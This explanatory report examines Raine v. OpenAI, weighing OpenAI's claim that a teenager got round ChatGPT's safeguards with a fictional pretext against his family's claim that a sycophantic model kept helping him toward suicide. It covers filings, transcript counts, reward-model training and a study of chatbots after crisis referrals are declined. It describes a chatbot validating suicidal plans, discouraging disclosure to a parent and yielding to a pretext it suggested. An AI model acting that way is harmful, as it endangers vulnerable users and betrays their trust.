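# Sycophancy or circumvention: who is answerable when a chatbot's safeguards fail a vulnerable user

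## What is the dispute, and what does a reader need to know first?

Companies that offer chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, equip them with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop them from giving harmful help. Safeguards include trained refusals, written rules, automatic detectors, account limits and human review. They sometimes fail, and several American families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they attribute at least partly to such failures. One of these suits, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died on 11 April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued in San Francisco that August.

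OpenAI and Raine's parents give incompatible accounts of the same conversations. OpenAI claims in a court filing, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, that Raine broke the terms of use, disguised his intentions and deliberately worked round the safety filters. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT kept helping because OpenAI had designed it to validate users and keep them talking, and that the chatbot itself suggested a creative purpose as a reason for asking. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

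Whether the user circumvented the safeguards or the model was sycophantic affects who is to blame, how much the family can recover, and what the developer needs to fix. OpenAI's account places most of the blame on the user, or on nobody, while the family's places it on the people who decided how ChatGPT should respond. Many American courts apply comparative fault, a rule that reduces damages by the share of fault assigned to the injured person. If a jury valued a loss at $10 million and put 30% of the fault on the user, the family would receive $7 million. When a user lies about a purpose, a developer can train the model not to take stated purposes at face value, or close accounts. Those measures do little if the user told the truth and the model went along anyway. In that case, the developer has to change what training rewards, or stop leaving the decision to the model.

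### How a chatbot gets its safety behaviour

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developer builds in stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts well which word fragment comes next. At this stage the model can continue almost any text, from a medical manual to an internet forum, but it doesn't reliably refuse any kind of request.

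Training on human preferences comes next. People compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer tunes the chatbot towards replies that score well. This training gives a chatbot much of its helpful manner, and developers also use it to teach refusals. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions. But Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, note that reward models trained on human feedback have the known side effect of favouring agreeable replies. A developer may therefore be using the same method to teach a model to decline some requests and to please the person making them.

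The developer's written rules set out, for its staff and the public, what all this training should achieve. OpenAI publishes its rules as the *Model Spec* (2025). The version of 12 February 2025 gives self-harm instructions as an example of harm a model could do simply by obeying its user, and makes an exception to obedience for requests in categories that call for "refusal or extra caution". In the 27 October version, the phrase is "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion is a reply that helps as far as the safety limits allow, for instance by staying general where detail would be dangerous. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, which clarifies how models should relate to teenagers.

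OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the Model Spec's rules into hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, and defaults, which they can. Rules against contributing to direct physical harm are hard rules, while the guidance on avoiding sycophancy is among the defaults.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's first Model Spec, in May 2024, replaced an older instruction to refuse with one to stay in conversations about suicide, and that the February 2025 version loosened the rules further. They treat each change as a reprogramming of ChatGPT, which assumes too much. OpenAI describes the document as a target, written mainly for human readers and usually set up to three months ahead of what the models do. Training can lag behind it, miss situations or accidentally teach something else. If the same was true in early 2025, the February text may not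 yet have shaped the model that Raine was using in April, whereas the May 2024 text had had almost a year to do so. OpenAI does train towards the document, so a change in it is some evidence, though not proof, of a change in the product.

OpenAI says that making the Model Spec public also helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". A harmful reply that breaks the published rules is evidence that training or some other safeguard failed, while one that follows them is more likely the result of a decision somebody made. The family argues that ChatGPT's replies to their son followed the rules and resulted from such a decision.

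OpenAI also has usage policies, which are rules for people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the conduct these policies may prohibit. OpenAI starts from these rules when it speaks of misuse, while the Raines base their talk of defective design on the rules for the model.

A detector, or classifier, is a program separate from the model that scores how likely a message, image or draft reply is to concern self-harm. The developer picks a threshold and attaches an action to it, such as blocking the reply or alerting a reviewer. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer people in danger but interrupts more people who are not. In August 2025 OpenAI conceded that its system had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier rated the content as less serious than it was. The Raines instead allege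 that OpenAI's detectors flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm but nothing ever stopped a conversation. If so, the lack of any effective action tied to the score was a bigger problem than the scoring.

### One message, layer by layer

Suppose someone who mostly uses ChatGPT for homework tells it that nothing feels worth the effort any more. A reader can roughly reconstruct what happens to that message from descriptions OpenAI published on different dates.

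1. The product assembles what the model will work from: the new message, the earlier turns (a turn is one message from the user plus the model's reply), and any saved memory or custom instructions. In 2026 OpenAI added what OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls safety summaries, short factual notes about warning signs in earlier conversations, which the system keeps for a limited time.
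2. Software looks for signs of acute distress and may pass the message to a different model. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes such a router. At first it sent sensitive parts of a conversation to reasoning models, which work at more length before replying. OpenAI then said that, for users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, it would send them to GPT-5 Instant instead, so that a helpful reply came sooner.
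3. The model writes a reply. Pretraining and preference training both act here, and so does the Model Spec, to the extent that training has instilled it. The intended reply acknowledges the feeling and, if the user expresses suicidal intent, points to help, which in the United States means the 988 crisis line.
4. A classifier checks the reply, and the system blocks it if it breaks the safety rules. OpenAI says that it applies stronger protections to minors and to people who have not logged in.
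5. People may become involved afterwards. In August 2025 OpenAI described human review for users who seemed to be planning harm to others, and said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for reasons of privacy. By April 2026 it could also notify parents who had linked their account to a teenager's, if its system and reviewers saw possible signs of acute distress.

The router, the parental alerts and the safety summaries all came after Adam Raine's death. In April 2025, a user's main protection was the model's own training, plus whatever the classifiers caught.

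OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the referral to a helpline was "built into model behavior". The same model was thus supposed to decline dangerous requests and send the person to a crisis line, so whatever weakened its refusals might also have weakened its referrals. In Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, by contrast, a separate classifier triggers a crisis banner, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. They report that Google's Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation when the system rates a message as very likely to concern self-harm or suicide.

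Suppose that an hour later the same person asks a practical question that thousands of people ask for ordinary reasons. A detector that scores one message at a time would find almost no sign of risk in it. The question looks alarming only alongside the earlier message, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 when it explained why it was training ChatGPT to take more account of context. The model, unlike the detector, has access to the earlier messages, but OpenAI has also said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer.

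### Refusal, sycophancy, circumvention, pretext

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, often while referring the user to a helpline. The request need not be sinister. The Raines give the example of ChatGPT declining to provide the full text of a recent book because the book is still under copyright.

Sycophancy is a model's learned tendency to agree with, flatter or please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers Canberra, the user insists it is Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. Sycophancy is different from kindness. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a skilled clinician validates a patient's pain and also gently challenges distorted thinking, and a sycophantic reply leaves out the challenge. They add that a chatbot that simply ends the conversation and displays a phone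 number may not be giving adequate support either, so refusing more often is not necessarily safer.

Circumvention is a user's deliberate attempt to get an answer that the safeguards were meant to withhold. For example, a pupil whose homework chatbot gives only hints might pose as the teacher to get the answer key. People call it a jailbreak when the user tries to get past safeguards trained into the model.

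In this report, a pretext is a harmless purpose given for a request, such as fiction or research, whether or not it is true. Someone who asks how a stage magician does a trick and says it is for a novel has offered a pretext even if the novel exists. The definition includes true purposes because the model usually cannot distinguish them from false ones. A novelist who gives a true purpose is not circumventing the safeguards. It is harder to say whether a user is circumventing them by adopting a purpose that the chatbot has just proposed, which is what the Raines allege happened.

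Circumvention is a claim about what a user meant to do, while sycophancy is a claim about how a model tends to respond. Both can be true of a single exchange, for example when a user gives a false purpose and the model accepts it too readily because training has made it agreeable. A transcript can help show circumvention by indicating what the user understood and intended, but evidence of sycophancy would have to come from the same model's answers to many people who write similar things, rather than from any single transcript.

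### The legal words

A lawsuit in the United States begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they say happened and which legal wrongs it amounts to. The defendant responds with an answer, which admits or denies the allegations and adds any defences.

The Raines plead both negligence and strict product liability. Negligence means that someone failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused harm, so the plaintiffs have to examine what OpenAI knew, what it tested, and what a careful company would have done. Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for an injury caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. Under each theory, the family claims that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. They describe ChatGPT as a product "and/or product-like software", an understandable hedge because the strict liability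 claims depend on whether a court will treat a chatbot as a product. The same theories recur in other suits. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, finds both strict liability claims in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, along with an accusation that the company deliberately aided and encouraged a suicide. A California court order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among a group of suits under a petition for coordination, a procedure that can bring similar cases from different counties before one judge.

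Unlike a denial, an affirmative defence defeats or reduces liability even if the plaintiffs prove what they allege, and the defendant normally has to prove it. In its answer, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It then argues that if anything about the event can count as a cause, it was Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted from NBC News in Tangermann, *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*). This is the misuse defence, the argument that the user's improper use of a product caused the harm and the product did not. Because the argument is conditional, OpenAI can make it without conceding that ChatGPT played any part.

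Neither a plaintiff's complaint nor the defendant's answer is proof of what happened. Even a ruling that lets a case go forward usually settles little about the facts, because at that stage the judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then give them a claim.

The caution matters more than usual in *Raine* because each side has chosen which parts of the conversations to make public. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, it adds that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. The best-known figures also come from the parties. OpenAI counts more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources or trusted people, and the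 family counts 377 flagged messages. Both counts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then answer the question.

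## What happened in the Raine case, and what does each side say?

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. The most detailed public account of the next seven months is the *First Amended Complaint*, in which his parents reproduce parts of his conversations and comment on them. Their lawyers chose and cut the excerpts. OpenAI objects to the selection but has not publicly said that anyone invented the quotations.

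### From homework to the last conversation

In the first weeks Raine asked about geometry, chemical formulas and Spanish verbs, and in October about California's rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he wrote that he was lonely, and that he felt nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk about it further. His parents object that it did not suggest a mental health professional. Around that time, a health problem also led him to switch to online schooling, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. Both that change and the chatbot may have contributed to his growing isolation.

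In December he told ChatGPT that knowing suicide was possible calmed him when his anxiety was bad, but that he never acted on intrusive thoughts. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". The Raines argue that his message should have triggered every safety protocol OpenAI had. But their excerpt of the reply may be incomplete. It opens with "First" and stops before any second point, so ChatGPT may have gone on to recommend help.

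By January 2025 Raine was paying for a ChatGPT subscription. His parents allege that he was also asking it about suicide methods and getting detailed answers, sometimes with crisis resources attached. By 10 March he had asked ChatGPT whether it would consider him suicidal. It replied that he was describing suicidal ideation, or persistent thoughts of suicide. When he added that he had prepared an attempt many times and stopped, it called this active ideation and told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. In other messages, undated in the complaint, he wrote that he was going to die that night. The Raines say ChatGPT gently suggested that he reach out for help and then continued the conversation.

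On 21 March he told ChatGPT that he was asking on behalf of a fictional character. Over the next two weeks he told it about four suicide attempts, according to the complaint. After the second he sent a photograph of an injury and asked whether anyone would notice, and ChatGPT suggested how he might cover it. After the third and fourth it advised him to get medical attention, although on 4 April it stopped urging him to do so when he played down his wounds. On 6 and 7 April he described his plans and their timing, and ChatGPT responded with what the Raines call "literary appreciation".

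Early on the morning of 11 April, Raine sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations, and ChatGPT assessed them. When he said outright what they were for, it replied that it knew what he was asking and kept answering. The reply also mentioned a date he had earlier named for his death, so the model must have had access to at least some of his previous disclosures. His mother found his body a few hours later.

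The complaint gives two different dates for an exchange between ChatGPT and the Raines' son about whether his parents would blame themselves. One page dates it to five days before his death, and another to the early hours of 10 April. The Raines allege that ChatGPT told him in this exchange that he did not owe anyone his survival, and offered to help him write to his parents.

### From the first complaint to OpenAI's answer

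Raine's parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and they sued on 26 August 2025. Their *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) made seven claims against three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. Four were for defective design and failure to warn. The other three were breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets a family pursue claims that the dead person could have brought. The complaint alleged that ChatGPT "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Three weeks after the filing, Matthew Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, told a Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had spent months coaching his son towards suicide.

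MLex's *OpenAI, Altman face amended California complaint over suicide* (2025) dates the amended complaint to 22 October. The seven claims stayed the same, but the document grew to 54 pages. Some additions concern events since August, such as OpenAI's admission, on the day of the first filing, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The Raines accept that this weakness exists but call the company's emphasis on it a distraction. Their main charge is now that OpenAI, to keep users engaged, deliberately removed a rule requiring refusal. They want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to verify ages, obtain parental consent for minors, tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, automatically end conversations about suicide methods, and submit to quarterly audits.

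OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. Its central claim is that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death (Bloomberg report in Carrier Management, 2025).

### Where the two accounts meet and part

Both sides accept that ChatGPT told Raine to seek help many times. The Oman Observer reports that his father saw helpline messages "again and again" while reading the chats, particularly where his son had asked for specific information. The Independent reports that the parents also said their son had bypassed the warnings. In the Senate, Raine's father complained that the hotline messages were cursory and that the chatbot kept helping.

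The two sides disagree about what those referrals did. The Raines allege a regular pattern in which their son asked about a method, ChatGPT answered in detail and sometimes added crisis resources, and he asked for more and got it. They also allege that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange. OpenAI blames the false reasons he gave for asking. But nobody needs a false reason to get past a referral that arrives with the answer. OpenAI's account can explain only the exchanges in which ChatGPT held something back until he gave a false reason. Neither side has published the number of those exchanges, which is probably the most important unpublished fact about the transcripts.

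The parties also describe Raine's relations with other people differently. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI says Raine told ChatGPT in his last days and weeks that he had "repeatedly reached out to people, including trusted persons in his life", and that they had ignored him. The family alleges that ChatGPT drew him away from those same people. When he said he was close only to his brother and to ChatGPT, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him that Raine let him see, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything.

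Both sides could use one episode in the complaint. On 24 March Raine told ChatGPT that he had tried to let his mother see a mark left by an attempt and she had said nothing. OpenAI could cite this as a cry for help that went unanswered. The Raines point to ChatGPT's reply, which told him that such a moment feels like confirmation of one's worst fears, and that he was not invisible to ChatGPT. Three days later it told him it was "wise", for now, to avoid opening up to his mother about this kind of pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out.

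OpenAI's point that appeals for help were ignored rests on what a distressed 16-year-old told a chatbot about people who could not give their side. After his first attempt, he also told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew. That seems to conflict with his account of asking for help, though he could have asked without mentioning an attempt. Even if everyone around him had failed to respond, that would not explain why ChatGPT advised him against telling his mother.

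The two sides have less to argue about over Raine's history. OpenAI says he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports its claim that his suicidal thoughts began at 11. The family's complaint contains a message in which he says the same. Thubron also reports OpenAI's claim that Raine told the chatbot he had increased his dose of a medication, and that it had worsened his depression and made him suicidal. The company adds that he told ChatGPT he had found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from at least one other AI service and a website. These claims bear mainly on whether ChatGPT caused the death, rather than on whether its safeguards worked. His history may even count against OpenAI on the question of safeguards, to the extent that he had disclosed it to ChatGPT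 before asking for practical help.

OpenAI also invokes its terms of use. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that these require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the self-harm passage from images of the filing that a Washington Post reporter had posted. Thubron mentions another clause, under which users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. Of these terms, only the rule against bypassing safeguards requires a finding of circumvention. A user who openly asked for harmful help and got it would have broken the self-harm rule without deceiving anyone. On the consent rule, the Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that their son was 16.

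Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the answer "disturbing" and said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Raine for breaking its terms. The Decoder reports that the family's side also accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o, the model Raine used, despite concerns about its flattery and safety. Edelson objects more to the blame than to the details. He could accept that Raine gave a false purpose and still argue, as he does, that ChatGPT's programming invited it.

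### Who first brought up fiction?

The complaint contains one exchange, on 21 March 2025, in which Raine claimed a fictional purpose. The family presents it as follows.

1. Raine asked a general question about methods of suicide and gave no reason for asking. ChatGPT answered it.
2. At the end of its answer ChatGPT offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and added that it was there for him if he was asking for personal reasons.
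3. He asked something more specific, without mentioning fiction.
4. ChatGPT resisted and gave him crisis resources.
5. He said that he was working on a character. ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and answered in greater detail.

ChatGPT mentioned fiction first, and Raine adopted it as a pretext after meeting resistance. OpenAI can fairly call this circumvention in the ordinary sense. Raine saw that ChatGPT had held back, and he gave it a reason that was almost certainly untrue, since within hours he was telling it about an attempt of his own. But ChatGPT gave the first answer without any pretext, and it had supplied the pretext for the second. The Raines say it "taught" him to get round the safeguards. That may overstate what was probably a routine offer to a possible novelist, although the offer also allowed for the possibility that he was asking for a personal reason.

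He had already written in December that the possibility of suicide calmed him. By 10 March he had said that he often fantasised about killing himself and had prepared an attempt many times, and ChatGPT had itself used the term "active suicidal ideation". The complaint places the undated messages about dying that night between 10 and 21 March, which suggests but does not establish that he sent them before the exchange about fiction.

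It is less clear than the Raines suggest that the model could take these disclosures into account on 21 March. They say that ChatGPT had "the full history" of Raine's suicidal thoughts, but the memory feature they describe saves only selected details from earlier conversations. The complaint doesn't specify whether he made his disclosures and asked his questions in the same conversation, though the failure wouldn't be his doing in either case. If it was the same conversation, the model should have had the earlier messages, and the failure would lie in how it used them. If he asked his questions in a separate conversation, the model may have had only a few saved notes, or nothing relevant, and the failure would lie in what OpenAI's system carried forward.

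The excerpt has two other gaps. It gives only a bracketed summary by the family's lawyers of what ChatGPT said at the fourth step, so a reader can't judge how firm or complete the refusal was. It also doesn't show whether Raine had claimed a fictional purpose before. By the family's account, he had been discussing methods with ChatGPT since January, and OpenAI alleges that he repeatedly disguised his purpose. If he had talked about writing fiction in February, ChatGPT's offer in March might have repeated something he had said.

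Later exchanges are harder for OpenAI to explain. From 22 March onwards, in every conversation the family quotes, Raine spoke of the attempts and plans as his own. On 11 April, he told ChatGPT plainly what his preparations were for and claimed no fictional purpose. Unless the sealed transcripts show otherwise, the fictional character can explain ChatGPT's answers on one evening in March but not its replies on the night Raine died.

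### What each count measures

On 27 December 2025 The Washington Post published an analysis of Raine's chats. Currier (2025) reproduces part of it in *74 suicide warnings and 243 mentions of hanging*, whose title gives the analysis's two headline figures. The data came from the family's attorneys, according to *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own* (Mukesh, 2025). Storyboard18 explains that both figures cover December to April and come from ChatGPT's messages, not Raine's. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* took an earlier count, 1,275 mentions of suicide, from the original complaint.

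| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | OpenAI's answer | Times ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources or trusted people | Whether ChatGPT also gave the help he had asked for |
| 74 | The Washington Post, in Storyboard18 | Alerts telling him to contact the national crisis line | Referrals to other people, and what followed each alert |
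| 243 | The Washington Post, in Storyboard18 | ChatGPT's mentions of hanging | Whether a mention was a warning, a discussion or an instruction |
| 1,275 | *First Amended Complaint* | ChatGPT's mentions of suicide, against 213 by Raine | The same, and how much longer ChatGPT's messages were |
| 377 | *First Amended Complaint* | Messages that OpenAI's moderation technology flagged for self-harm | When the scoring took place and whether anyone at OpenAI saw it |

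OpenAI's figure and the Post's 74 are compatible, because OpenAI includes referrals to trusted people and the Post counts only alerts about the crisis line. The remainder, at least 27, could be suggestions to talk to a relative or see a doctor. The total depends heavily on how generously one counts. On 27 March, ChatGPT advised against confiding in his mother, but it also offered to help him think through who might be safest to talk to, if he ever wanted to. A generous reader could count that offer as a referral to a trusted person, while the Raines quote the exchange as an example of isolation.

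The 74 alerts would average slightly more than one every two days if spread evenly from the start of December to his death. According to the complaint, he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March, and in his final weeks he sent over 300 messages in a single day. The alerts seem few for that volume, though most of his messages may not have needed one. The average rate of alerts also doesn't show whether they came when he was in most danger.

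The 1,275 mentions of suicide are weaker evidence than they look. ChatGPT usually writes more than the person it is answering, so it tends to use any word under discussion more often. The name of the American crisis line, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, also contains the word, so a single helpline message can raise both OpenAI's count of referrals and the family's count of mentions.

The 243 mentions of a particular method are harder to explain away, since a message directing someone to a helpline has little reason to name a method. Storyboard18 reports that ChatGPT brought it up far more often than Raine did. Some of those mentions may still have come in replies that urged him to stop or answered direct questions. In their complaint, the Raines separately count 42 "discussions" of the same subject, but they don't define a discussion, so nobody can turn the two numbers into a ratio.

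Of the 377 flags, 181 had a confidence score above 50%, including 23 above 90%. The other 196, more than half, scored 50% or below, so the trend is more informative than the total. The Raines say that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and a steady rise in one teenager's account is a stronger signal than any one borderline message.

The Raines don't explain how they obtained the scores. They describe them as a real-time record kept by OpenAI, but they also refer to the company's Moderation API, a scoring tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. If their lawyers ran the messages through that tool after Adam's death, the 377 flags would show only what OpenAI could have detected, which would support a claim that the company should have been looking. Scores recorded during the conversations would support the family's graver claim,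 that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis as it unfolded and nothing happened. OpenAI's internal logs could quickly settle when the scores were produced.

However, according to the complaint, the photograph Raine sent on his last night scored 0% for self-harm. The detector missed the most dangerous item in the history, although the model, judging by its reply, seems to have recognized what the photograph showed. A rule that stopped conversations only when the detector's score was high would not have acted on that image, though it might have acted on messages from the preceding weeks.

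The Raines say that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, because it already does so when users ask for copyrighted text. Their examples don't quite support this. In one, ChatGPT declines to reproduce a book, and in another it declines to create an image of a public figure and invites the user to ask for something else. Neither quoted reply ends the conversation. The examples do show that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse requests firmly, which is a smaller point but still relevant to the answers it gave Raine.

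Choosing between the two accounts would require a record of every request for practical help, showing whether ChatGPT answered it, whether it had first declined, and whether Raine gave a false purpose in between. None of the five figures provides this record or counts pretexts. OpenAI's version would be largely right if most of the harmful answers followed a refusal and then a false purpose. If ChatGPT gave most of them on the first request, with or without a phone number attached, circumvention would be a minor factor.

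### Which transcripts are public?

On 17 December 2025 OpenAI was still waiting for the court to decide how much of the sealed record to make public. Two days later PolitiFact quoted from portions the family had provided. The full conversations were still not public when the Post's analysis appeared on 27 December, according to the passage Currier reproduces.

At the end of 2025, the public could read the excerpts in the two complaints and whatever the family's side had shown to journalists. OpenAI had paraphrased or briefly quoted some of Raine's messages in its answer, but said it had limited how much sensitive material it cited. The family's side had therefore chosen nearly all the published dialogue, which is a reason to expect the public excerpts to be worse for OpenAI than the full record would be. On the other hand, if OpenAI is right that the family wanted only a select portion kept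 sealed, they were content for most of the record to come out, which is weak evidence that they did not expect it to contradict them.

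## Why does a chatbot give way on requests it was trained to refuse?

Training a chatbot to refuse a request makes a refusal more probable but does not guarantee it, because other influences can outweigh that training. One is sycophancy. Training that rewards pleasing replies also discourages unwelcome ones, such as refusals. Another is the user's stated purpose, which can make a request the model should decline look like one it may answer.

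### How a slight taste for agreement grows

The reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies, gives each reply a score. Developers commonly convert two scores into a prediction with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If reply A scores a and reply B scores b, then

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 for reply A gives about 73%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. This procedure doesn't account for why a rater chose a reply, so a winning reply gets a higher score whether it won because it was accurate or because it took the user's side.

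Suppose raters see many pairs of equally well-written replies, one agreeing with the user and one candidly disagreeing, and choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time. The scores that best fit those choices are about 0.2 higher for the agreeable reply.

The developer then tunes the chatbot towards higher-scoring replies. If the score were all that counted, the chatbot would end up agreeing every time, since even a tiny lead makes agreement the better choice. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. With the standard form of that penalty, the ideal result is

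new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((a − b)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take a chatbot that initially agrees half the time. If β is 1, it ends up agreeing 55% of the time, which matches the raters' taste. If β is 0.1, the figure is 88%, and if β is 0.05, it is 98%. The raters had a mild preference and the chatbot has acquired a habit. Real training involves far more than two replies and doesn't reach the ideal result, so these invented numbers illustrate only how amplification can happen.

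A refusal competes with other possible replies in the same way. When a request is blatant, safety training should make a refusal so much more likely than the alternatives that a bias toward agreement makes little difference. The gap is probably smaller when someone describes a plan without asking for instructions, or has just complained that a warning felt cold. Sycophancy is therefore a more natural explanation for the consoling replies that the Raines quote than for the technical ones.

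### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of this kind of failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to make the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

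OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

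A small change in how training weights its reward signals can make a chatbot more agreeable. Suppose the main signal scores the candid reply 0.3 higher, and user feedback scores the agreeable one 0.5 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply leads by 0.14. If it has 60%, the agreeable reply leads by 0.02. If β, the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 0.1 and that model is equally likely to give either reply, the share of agreeable replies rises from 20% to 55%, even though nobody decided that the chatbot should flatter people.

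OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. User approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy, however, because sycophantic answers can also please users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

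OpenAI tested answers about suicide before releases, but it says that the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm done by "a malicious user". That focus makes sense for weapons or cyberattacks, but less so for a lonely person who isn't trying to get around safeguards and could be harmed by an agreeable reply.

The episode is weaker evidence in *Raine* than it first appears, because Adam Raine died two weeks before the update came out. The *First Amended Complaint* quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the April update, not the version he had used. His version was probably close to the one OpenAI restored, which it described as more balanced. But OpenAI also says that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". This suggests that the company knew of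 the problem before the update, but it doesn't show how sycophantic the model was in March.

The Raines say that OpenAI made the model agreeable on purpose, to keep people talking. OpenAI says that it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Its account of the April update is consistent with an accident, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes unintended side effects of trying to be useful and supportive. However, the company also lists "usage patterns" among its measures in pre-release trials, so a version that people used more could have looked better, whatever anyone intended. Internal records of how OpenAI weighed that measure would be better evidence of motive than the model's agreeableness.

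### When a user turns down a helpline

Sycophancy should also show up when a distressed user doesn't want what the safeguards offer. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Redirection here means urging someone to seek help outside the conversation, from a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person.

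The researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026, 150 with each chatbot. A simulated user began by disclosing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intent to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Once the chatbot stopped recommending help, or the user had declined it ten times, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

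Every conversation included a recommendation to seek help, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. On average, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94 of the user's ten refusals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

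| Chatbot | Conversations in which it still recommended help after ten refusals | Replies to a refusal that urged outside help | Replies to a refusal that asked about the user's safety | Replies to a refusal that offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 89.5% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.6% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
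| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

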